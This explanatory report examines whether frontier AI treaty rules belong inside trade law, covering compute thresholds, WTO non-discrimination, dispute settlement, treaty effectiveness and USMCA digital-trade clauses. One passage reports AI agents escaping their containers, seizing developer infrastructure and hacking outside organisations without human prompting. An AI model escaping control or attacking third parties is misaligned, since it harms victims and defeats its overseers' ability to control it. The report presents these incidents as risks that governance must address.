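# Designing an international treaty on frontier AI: inside trade law, outside it, or both

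## What is a frontier AI treaty, and where does trade law come in?

A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement among states on the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits that development, including the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

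Many proposals for such a treaty take nuclear or climate agreements as their model. Trade law is also relevant, because frontier AI runs on chips traded across borders, and customers often use the models as a service from a company in another country. States already have binding agreements on both kinds of trade, including procedures for settling disputes, and any new AI treaty would have to fit alongside them.

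### What frontier AI is and why its risks cross borders

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, explaining a chemistry paper and planning a trip, without a separate design for each. Developers also run models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems at a given time, so treaty drafters need a definition they can update as new models appear.

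Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI's risks come from loss of control over autonomous systems, rogue actors who want weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Treaty drafters mostly focus on loss of control and misuse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, leaves out labour markets and inequality because the proposals do not directly apply to them.

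Developers have already lost control of some AI agents. In the spring of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped the software containers meant to hold them and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They then planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, broke in and stole private information, all without human prompting. Trager, a scholar of AI governance at Oxford, gives this account in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Trager adds that other developers, including Google and the Chinese company Tencent, have found their agents hacking outside businesses and even governments. The victim of such an attack can be in a different country from the developer.

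Scholefield and colleagues found two further reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to national law. The first is competition between states. A state that holds its own companies to strict tests bears the burden immediately, while a rival without tests may pull ahead, so each has a motive to neglect safety. The second is verification, because the hardware supply chain runs through many countries and no single government can see all of it.

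The argument goes further for those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, argues that such a system would threaten people everywhere, no matter where it was built. If so, one serious gap in coverage could defeat a treaty. An agreement among most of the leading states would still reduce ordinary cyberattacks or weapons misuse, so the number of countries a treaty needs depends a good deal on which danger its drafters fear most.

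### Why treaties reach for chips and compute

Computing power is harder to hide than algorithms, which spread in papers and conversations, or data, which anyone can copy in minutes. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers through repeated arithmetic, and the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. The European Union's AI Act places a general-purpose model in a stricter category once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so it would need about 800 years to reach that total, while ten thousand of them would need about a month. Anyone training at this scale in a reasonable time has to buy, house and power thousands of specialised chips.

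Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell to it, and lawyers can specify an amount of compute in a treaty. Refusing to sell is a realistic option because so few countries supply the essential inputs. Trager lists the Netherlands for lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), Germany for optical equipment, South Korea for memory, and Japan and Taiwan for chipmaking materials. Ownership of the finished computing power is also concentrated, with American firms controlling roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

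Most proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, a limit in FLOP above which treaty rules apply. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and most are below the 10^26 FLOP at which the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, also proposes a hardware threshold. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the rules for computing clusters start at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, a figure chosen to exempt most household use.

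Compute is only a stand-in for danger, though. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through each year unless the parties keep lowering it.

Another objection is that withholding chips may become less effective with use, which matters for any treaty that relies on it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. Making phone chips is still far short of building a training cluster, however, and the American lead in compute remains large.

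### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, and no world legislature can impose rules on states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how states give that consent.

Negotiators first settle a text and formally adopt it, and governments then sign it. Under most important treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has custody of several nuclear treaties, explains that a signature shows willingness to continue the process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in the national parliament. A state that did not sign at the outset can join later by accession, which the World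 Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes has the same legal effect as ratification. Even then, the treaty may bind nobody until it enters into force, typically after a set number of ratifications.

Each step can take years. The Vienna Convention needed 35 states to join and did not enter into force until 1980, eleven years after its adoption. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it. To ratify a treaty, the United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, whereas Congress has approved modern trade agreements by simple majorities in both houses. The choice between a treaty and a trade agreement can therefore affect whether the United States is able to join.

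Once in force, a treaty legally binds its parties but not states that stay out of it. A party cannot use its own domestic law to justify breaking the treaty.

A declaration, by contrast, records a political commitment and creates no legal duty. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and UN members to explore a new international institution. Nothing in the text would make a test mandatory for anyone, and the word "binding" does not appear in it, although Garekar's newspaper report described it as a call for binding oversight. It also creates no agency, technical threshold or testing regime, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The American and Chinese presidents' joint statement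 of November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, is also a political commitment without legal force; China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls it brief and non-binding.

Non-binding texts can have large effects when markets respond to them. Trager's example is the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, which began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. About 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards, largely because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. This is some evidence that commercial consequences can matter more than legal form, and it is one reason people who design AI agreements are interested in trade.

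### The trade regime and policy space

The trade regime is a set of binding agreements in which states limit their barriers to each other's commerce. Its central institution is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which was founded in 1995 and has more than 160 members, including the United States, China and the European Union. WTO agreements divide commerce by type, and frontier AI does not clearly belong to any one type.

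Chips and servers are goods, so they fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The GATT, first concluded in 1947, caps tariffs and, subject to exceptions, forbids members to ban or ration imports and exports. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, and so belongs under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATS is looser because each member promises open access and equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed, so obligations vary by country.

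The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory requirements for products and the procedures for testing them. A government may set such requirements for safety, but they must not restrict trade more than that aim requires. The agreement applies only to goods, so it would cover a safety rule for a robot containing an AI model but probably not the same rule for a chatbot on a website. Lawyers still disagree about whether a downloaded model counts as a good.

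All of these agreements share a principle of non-discrimination, which has two parts. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to one country's products must give it to like products from every other WTO member. Under national treatment, a member may not treat imports worse than like domestic products once they have entered its market. The most-favoured-nation rule for goods covers exports as well as imports, which will matter for chip exports.

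Free trade agreements are the main permitted departure from equal treatment. In these agreements, two or more states give each other better terms than they give the rest of the world, and often add rules on subjects that the WTO has barely touched. Many recent ones have chapters on digital trade, in which the parties promise to let data cross borders, or promise not to make foreign companies hand over their source code as a condition of sale.

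A government that believes another has broken WTO rules can take the dispute to a panel. If it wins and the other side does not change its law, it can get permission to retaliate, for instance with higher tariffs. The system has been weaker since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body was left with too few judges to hear a case. Even so, few other fields of international law give governments such a direct way to make a breach expensive.

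These treaty commitments reduce states' policy space, their freedom to regulate for public purposes. Trade agreements restore some of it through exceptions, including those for health and national security. In the AI debate, policy space is also about development. At the Barbados summit, Xinhua reported, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

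An AI treaty would also reduce governments' policy space. Trade rules mostly limit the restrictions governments may impose, while a treaty on frontier AI would set the minimum that every party has to require of its developers. The two can coexist as long as trade rules permit that minimum, and much of the legal argument about AI and trade concerns whether they would.

### One safety test, three roles for trade law

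Suppose a country bars companies from selling access to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until an approved laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Trade law can include such a rule, limit what it may require, or provide penalties for breaking it.

States can write the test into a trade agreement. Each party would promise to require it and perhaps to accept results from the others' laboratories, so that a developer goes through it only once. If one government quietly stopped testing its own companies' models, its partners could use the agreement's dispute procedure and eventually raise tariffs, so the states would not need to build a new tribunal. But a rule about sale takes effect late. OpenAI's agents did their damage from inside the company that was running them, and a model that a developer keeps for its own research may never reach a market. Trade agreements can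 also contain duties about development, but their negotiators and panels have far less experience with those.

Trade law becomes a constraint when the country acts alone. Suppose all its own developers train below 10^26 FLOP, so in practice only foreign models face the test. The exporters' government could complain that the rule, though neutrally worded, treats imports worse than domestic products. It could also object that the testing laboratories demand source code that a trade agreement protects, or that they accept test certificates from one foreign country but not another. The regulating country would answer that its aim is safety and rely on trade law's exceptions. Whoever would win, a cautious ministry may weaken the rule to avoid a complaint.

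Trade law becomes a source of penalties when the test belongs to a separate AI treaty and some states refuse to join. Parties to the treaty could refuse to buy AI services from those states or to sell them chips. Trager proposes a similar arrangement without a treaty, in which a standards body would certify countries whose regulation is good enough, and its members would exchange AI technology only with those countries. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they get access to markets.

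Governments can use trade tools to restrict AI models as well as hardware. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The case shows how quickly such a measure can take effect, but one government's power over a company on its own soil is weak evidence of whether a group of states could hold out against a large country outside the treaty.

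The constraint also applies to penalties. If a treaty party buys tested models from other parties but bans equally well-tested ones from a non-party, it is discriminating by origin, which the most-favoured-nation rule forbids. The non-party never agreed to the AI treaty, so the treaty cannot take away its rights under the WTO agreements. If it is a WTO member, it can challenge the ban before a panel, and the parties would then have to defend their penalty under the exceptions.

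## Could frontier AI rules be made and enforced through trade agreements?

Trade agreements already mention AI, but mostly to record that governments intend to cooperate on it. They could also include binding rules on frontier AI, such as a mandatory safety test for the largest models, if governments are willing to adopt such rules and trade institutions can enforce them.

### What trade agreements say about AI

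The free trade agreement that China and Mauritius signed in 2019 mentions AI only in passing. Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, identify it as the first trade agreement to mention AI. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, identify the 2020 Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement as the first with a full article on AI. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, instead identify the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) as the first, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020, two months before the Australia–Singapore agreement.

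DEPA's AI article is typical of later ones. Its parties "shall endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty, but here the duty is only to try. If one party never adopted a framework, a partner that complained would have to show that the party had made no real effort, and a consultation paper or a few workshops would probably be enough to rebut the complaint. The partner would also struggle to establish what the framework should have covered, because none of the five agreements that Li and Tanita compared defines AI. Other verbs in these clauses ("recognise", "acknowledge", "promote") are weaker still. The clauses are 150 to 350 words long, and negotiators copy them. South Korea and Singapore took the passage on AI's importance word for word from the Australian agreement.

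The same governments accept binding duties on digital trade. Li and Tanita found binding provisions on cross-border data flows in all eight recent agreements they examined, although DEPA exempts its data rules from dispute settlement. So habit alone doesn't explain why digital negotiators use soft wording on AI, which Kushe and Mugdha attribute to a lack of precedent or consensus.

Counts of AI clauses vary with what researchers include. Li and Tanita found five agreements with provisions dedicated to AI in late 2023. By January 2025, 14 Asia-Pacific agreements mentioned AI and nine had provisions specifically about it, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), which put the worldwide share at 2.5 percent. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 agreements that provide for AI to some extent, but also cite a WTO figure of 2 percent from October 2025. Eighteen agreements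 would be nearly 4 percent of the more than 467 covered by September 2026 in the dataset that Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller describe in *TAPED*. The WTO probably applied a stricter test of what counts as a provision.

A more useful measure is how binding the rules are. In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on how prominently rules on each subject appear and how firmly they bind. They included rules on data and computing facilities that affect AI, even where the text doesn't mention AI. They found that countries come to cover the same subjects faster than they accept the same legal duties, and that a small group of countries writes the templates that most others adopt.

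The newest agreements fit this pattern. On 14 November 2026 the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and lists AI among its subjects, but reports suggest that the AI part is soft. Head Topics' *ASEAN Signs Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) refers to "cooperation on emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence", alongside common rules on payments and source code. Moroses (2026), in *EU, Canada Seal Digital Trade Deal Amid Closer Partnership*, reported that the EU and Canada concluded a digital trade agreement on 30 October. It has binding obligations, but the summary by the Greek technology site InfoCom covers data flows, electronic contracts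 and spam and does not mention AI. The two sides negotiated the agreement in less than eight months, which is fast for a binding treaty.

Governments have so far dealt with AI as a security matter outside trade agreements. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, issued a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Washington and Beijing have also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though it was not yet operating by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng handled those talks, so economic officials can evidently negotiate about AI safety.

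### The case for the trade route

Kushe and Mugdha, two lawyers, consider a global AI treaty improbable, if not impossible, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI on such different premises. Pairs of countries still negotiate free trade agreements, so AI rules could develop there, one agreement at a time, and later contribute to a wider agreement. Kushe and Mugdha do not present this approach as a substitute for a multilateral agreement.

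Their proposals address the weaknesses of the existing clauses. Each agreement would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" in an annex that a joint committee could amend. The committee, a standing body on "AI and Digital Trust", would also interpret the provisions and carry out joint audits where necessary. Any "shall endeavour" clause would come with a timetable for making it binding.

The annex would be especially useful for frontier AI because a committee could lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, without sending the whole treaty back to parliaments. But that only works if governments trust the committee with this power. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP could put many more companies under the rules, and a legislature might well want to vote on that.

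Kushe and Mugdha also want the parties to report AI safety incidents and system failures that may cross borders. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would be an obvious case. Governments can report incidents without agreeing on how to regulate AI to prevent them. A reporting duty would be most useful in an agreement that includes the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

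Another proposal would require a party to notify its partners before restricting exports of chips or computing equipment, except in urgent national security circumstances. Because governments usually defend chip controls on security grounds, this exception could cover most of the cases that matter.

Some of the proposals would conflict with a limit on frontier development. Kushe and Mugdha want parties to ensure affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power for countries that are building their own models. This addresses a real concern about policy space and development, but a treaty that caps large training runs would have to ration computing power. Their article is about making AI trade predictable and accountable, and it does not propose a ceiling on training.

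*Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023), a Brookings Institution report funded partly by IBM and google.org, made an earlier case for the trade route. Borrowing from WTO agreements, Meltzer proposes that parties base their AI regulation on international standards, as the TBT Agreement requires for products, and on a risk assessment, as the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires. They would also work towards recognising each other's AI audits, which would spare developers repeated tests and give them a reason to support the arrangement.

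Enforcement is another argument for using trade agreements. A public health article, *International trade and investment law*, quotes the view that trade treaties are "almost always more enforceable" than treaties on health, human rights, labour or the environment. The WTO can authorise retaliation in a different sector when retaliation in the same one would be ineffective, so a country with no AI industry could in principle respond to a broken AI commitment with tariffs on cars.

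Trade negotiations also let governments exchange concessions on unrelated subjects. A state that sees little benefit in AI testing might accept it in return for better market access for its beef or textiles. Negotiators of a treaty on AI alone have fewer concessions to offer.

Large economies already use tariffs to change other countries' laws on unrelated matters. *Actions by the United States in the Investigations Under Section 301* (2026), a US government document, records a proposal for 10 percent tariffs on most goods from economies including Canada, the European Union and Mexico, for the stated reason that they ban imports made with forced labour but do not effectively enforce the ban. Argentina and Bangladesh were on the same list even though both had made commitments on such bans in trade deals with Washington, so a smaller state might doubt that a promise in a trade agreement will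 protect it.

### Do trade treaties work better than others?

The best-known evidence is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects, and found 224. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled in a meta-analysis. These gave 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties, each with more than two countries. Since the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade volumes, the researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale.

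Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

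Trade treaties have an advantage that has little to do with their drafting, which is that exporters want governments to keep them. The case for putting AI rules into trade agreements may therefore be weaker than it looks. A company that loses a foreign market because another government broke its promise will complain to its own government, often with the evidence ready. Exporters also press their own government to obey the rules, because retaliation would probably hit them. An agreement on children's rights or clean air has no comparable group with money at stake in every member state.

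Governments also often sign trade agreements with countries where they expect trade to grow, and some of that growth might have happened anyway. The studies in the review try to correct for this to varying degrees. A separate meta-analysis, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive average effect on trade, but the estimates differ widely in size and direction. Overall, the evidence that trade treaties increase trade is fairly good, but it is much less useful for judging whether putting a safety rule in a trade treaty would make the rule work.

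One of the review's findings counts against choosing trade agreements for their enforcement mechanisms. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had such a mechanism. If so, dispute panels and retaliation are not the main reason these treaties succeeded. The interests behind them are a more likely reason, and drafters cannot transfer those interests to frontier AI by choosing a different kind of treaty.

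Outside trade and finance, though, enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only one of four design features that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no association with better results. A frontier AI treaty resembles a security treaty more than a tariff agreement, so this finding supports including penalties, whether the treaty is inside or outside trade law. But the finding is a correlation from a modest number of treaties, and states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

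The review also offers some support for the bilateral route. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a text to accommodate everyone. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI compute, so a small agreement could cover much of frontier development if it included both countries.

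### What the WTO can still decide

A rule on frontier AI in the WTO agreements would apply to 166 members at once. But in practice the WTO decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including one to relax the consensus requirement. "There will never be consensus to relax consensus," the trade scholar Robert Wolfe told a Canadian parliamentary committee in October 2026, in remarks adapted as Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026).

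In March 2026, WTO members failed to agree on extending a promise, in place since 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streaming. The promise lapsed on 30 March, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Developing countries were concerned about lost customs revenue, while the United States and the European Union wanted to make the promise permanent. A binding limit on AI development would require far more of governments than this promise did.

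Some WTO members have tried to go ahead without the rest through a plurilateral agreement on electronic commerce, which would permanently ban the same duties among its participants. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) counts 67 participants, about 40 percent of the WTO's members, while the Mail & Guardian gives 60 as of May 2026. The agreement's supporters want to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement, which would make it part of WTO law for the members that accept it. But they have not obtained the consensus that this step also requires, which must include members the agreement would not bind.

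The participants then announced interim arrangements, which became the focus of the dispute. They asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives ratifications, and planned to use WTO staff for support, including in disputes. At a meeting in July 2026, Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected that members had not been consulted about the use of WTO institutions. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had. The United States and Brazil, which usually support plurilateral work, also raised questions, and the American delegation said the agreement "is not a WTO agreement". Okonjo-Iweala defended the decision to certify it as compatible with international law. In September the group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions.

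A group of states with a plurilateral agreement on frontier AI would face the same choice. They could try to add it to Annex 4, but any WTO member could block that, even one with no frontier developers. Or they could conclude it outside the WTO, but they would then need their own way to settle disputes, because WTO panels hear disputes only under the WTO's own agreements.

Dispute settlement works better than rule-making at the WTO, but a losing government can still block a ruling. Panels hear cases and issue rulings, but a ruling does not take effect while it is under appeal, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States has objected to new appointments. A WTO official quoted in the Mail & Guardian counted 25 of these appeals "into the void", four of them in the past year.

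Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. So if the WTO adopted a rule on frontier AI, the United States, which has the most compute, could lose a case and prevent retaliation by filing an appeal. Wolfe argues that people notice broken rules and overlook ordinary compliance, and the WTO Secretariat estimates that 72 percent of goods trade still takes place under most-favoured-nation terms. This is a fair defence of the trading system as a whole, but it is less reassuring about a safety rule that might have to constrain a single powerful state.

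The paralysis matters less for Kushe and Mugdha's plan, because bilateral and regional agreements usually have their own dispute panels. However, their coverage is narrow, and a small economy in a bilateral agreement with a large one has little to retaliate with.

### The TBT Committee as a forum

The WTO also gives governments a way to question each other's regulations that does not depend on new treaties or appeals. Under the TBT Agreement, a government must notify other members of a planned mandatory product requirement if it departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade. It must do so while it can still change the draft. Other governments can comment or raise a "specific trade concern" at a meeting of the TBT Committee, where the regulating government has to explain the requirement. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo,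 2024) points out that governments already notify AI rules in this way. Across all WTO agreements, members submitted 6,468 notifications in 2025.

Suppose a country wants to require that AI models in household robots be tested for dangerous capabilities. In the committee, other governments could ask how it chose the tests, whether foreign laboratories may carry them out, and why a less strict requirement would not be enough. Countries with few AI specialists could read the draft and borrow from it. If the rule was badly designed, the country might improve it before it became law, without anyone filing a case.

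The committee cannot order a government to do anything. Da Fonseca Azevedo also notes that members have not settled their terminology for AI or whether AI fits the agreement. A larger problem for frontier AI is that the committee examines rules that governments have made or plan to make. If a government requires no tests, it has nothing to notify, and other members have no rule to raise a trade concern about. The procedure can therefore expose rules that are too strict or clumsy, but a frontier AI treaty would mainly have to deal with governments that do too little.

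International standards could partly make up for this. Under the TBT Agreement, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their requirements. By August 2024, the joint AI subcommittee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, had published 31 standards and was developing 36 more. If it produced a good standard for testing frontier models, governments that decided to regulate would have a strong reason to adopt it, at least for goods, but governments that chose not to regulate could still go without a standard.

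### Could a trade panel judge a training limit?

Suppose two countries agree in a trade treaty that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP without the other's approval. One of them later suspects that a company in the other has gone over the limit and takes the case to a panel.

A government that brought a complaint would first have to prove the breach. The evidence in a tariff dispute is usually a published law or a customs bill, but in an AI dispute it would be chip logs and electricity records inside a data centre on the other side's territory. Trade panels can ask governments for information and consult experts, but they have no inspectors who can enter a building. A respondent could refuse to hand over the records on national security grounds. The panel might then draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, which is a weak basis for heavy penalties against a major power.

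*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains why different treaties need different kinds of enforcement. WTO members exchange concessions, and each watches the others because it wants the benefits they promised. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which the article gives as the reason independent inspection matters so much. A limit on AI training is more like disarmament, because if one developer loses control of a dangerous system, countries that never traded with its home state may suffer too.

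The comparison with disarmament is inexact, however, because developers have a commercial interest in whether their rivals obey a training limit. A developer that obeys the limit could lose customers to a foreign rival that breaks it to train a more capable model. The developer would have good reason to complain, and perhaps the expertise to notice the violation. It would not have that reason if the rival used the model only for internal research.

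Trade penalties might also be too small to enforce AI rules. WTO retaliation has to match the trade that the complaining country lost. When Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, arbitrators in 2007 limited its retaliation to $21 million a year. A forbidden training run might not reduce the other party's exports at all, so the permitted retaliation could be close to zero, however dangerous the model. Negotiators could avoid this by writing fixed penalties into the agreement, but they would first have to agree on how large those penalties should be.

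The procedure is also slow. WTO rules normally allow 60 days for consultations before a government can request a panel, and the panel then has six to nine months to report, a target that many miss. A training run on a large enough cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Trade remedies aim to make a government comply in future, which suits a tariff that it can repeal. By the time of a ruling on a training run, the model would already exist and the company might have copied it.

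A trade panel is much better placed to judge duties that leave a public record. It could decide whether a government had passed a law requiring safety tests, given the promised notice of an export control, or refused certificates from a partner's approved laboratory. Trade lawyers ordinarily handle such questions, and duties of this kind make up a good part of what Kushe and Mugdha propose.

A panel enforcing a training limit could rely on another body's findings of fact. Under the GATT, when a country restricts imports because it is short of foreign currency, WTO members must already accept the International Monetary Fund's findings about its reserves. A trade agreement could similarly oblige panels to accept an AI inspectorate's finding that a training run had passed the threshold, and leave them to decide only on the consequences. States would first have to create the inspectorate and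 give it the right to enter data centres, which no existing trade agreement does.

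## How do trade rules limit a state's own AI regulation?

A government that opens a market cannot foresee everything companies will later sell in it. In the early 1990s the United States promised under the GATS to open its market for "other recreational services". A decade later Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted online casinos, argued that this promise covered internet gambling, which US federal law prohibited. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the promise did cover gambling, and treated the prohibition as a limit of zero on the number of suppliers.

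People who want to keep AI governance out of trade law fear that trade commitments will be used to challenge safety rules. A state that committed years ago to open its computer services market, or that promises today to let data cross its borders, might later face a complaint that its rule on frontier models breaks that commitment.

How much trade rules limit a state's AI regulation depends on their wording. Some of the strictest wording in force is in the digital trade chapter of the 2020 United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which Global Affairs Canada publishes under its Canadian name, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*.

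### Source code and algorithms

Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, no party may require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code" owned by a company from another party as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Source code is the text of a program as its developers write it. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in that code, and the agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps". The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, has a narrower ban that covers only the source code of mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

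It is unclear how much of a frontier model the USMCA ban protects. The programs that train and run the model are clearly source code. But the model's abilities come mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which nobody writes as a sequence of steps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on American constitutional law, compares weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, but a trade panel would not have to follow that comparison.

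The industry's lobbying also suggests that the USMCA does not already bar governments from requesting information on how model weights operate. In a July 2026 letter to the US Trade Representative (USTR), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote that technology companies wanted the agreement to bar such requests (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The companies would have less reason to ask for this if the agreement already did it.

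Article 19.16 as written probably allows a rule that gives auditors access to weights, but probably bars one that makes a foreign developer show its training code before it can sell the model, unless an exception applies. Many safety tests need neither weights nor training code, because the testers only question the finished model and study its answers.

Irion (2021) was more worried. In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for a German consumer federation, Irion concluded that a source-code clause would restrict the EU's right to regulate AI. Graces quotes the study's finding that such clauses also protect interfaces "indispensable for audits". On that reading, a developer might object even to a question-and-answer test. That objection would be harder to make under the USMCA, because its ban doesn't mention interfaces.

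The ban also applies only to software owned by a company or person from another party. The US government can therefore demand code from an American developer without breaching it, and the Warren–Schakowsky letter overstates the ban where it suggests otherwise. The ban limits Canada and Mexico more than the United States, because their regulators deal mainly with foreign frontier models.

### Data flows and the location of computers

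Under Article 19.11 of the USMCA, no party may "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information" when a company covered by the agreement needs the transfer for its business. A government may make an exception if its measure is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, does not discriminate arbitrarily, and restricts transfers no more than the objective requires.

Model weights are also information, so a rule that forbids developers to copy them to data centres abroad would restrict a cross-border transfer. A government might adopt such a rule for a dangerous model because thieves or a hostile government could reach the weights more easily there, but it would have to show that the restriction was necessary. Privacy rules already raise the same issue. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that other parties could challenge Montana's and California's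 laws on exports of sensitive personal data.

Article 19.12 of the USMCA bars a party from requiring a company to "use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" as a condition for doing business there. This could affect a rule that anyone selling a frontier model must run it in domestic data centres, where inspectors could check the logs or order a shutdown. The CPTPP's version contains a public policy exception, but Article 19.12 has none, so a government defending such a rule would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The government could still inspect any data centre that a company chose to build on its territory.

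The WTO's plurilateral agreement on electronic commerce contains none of these three bans. In *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, the National Board of Trade Sweden regrets that the agreement has no commitments on data flows or against forced transfers of source code. The United States, the leading exporter of AI services, had long supported such commitments, but for a time it shared the critics' concern. It withdrew its support in October 2023, citing "the right to regulate in the public interest", according to Gao's *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*. Talks on these subjects then halted, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations*.

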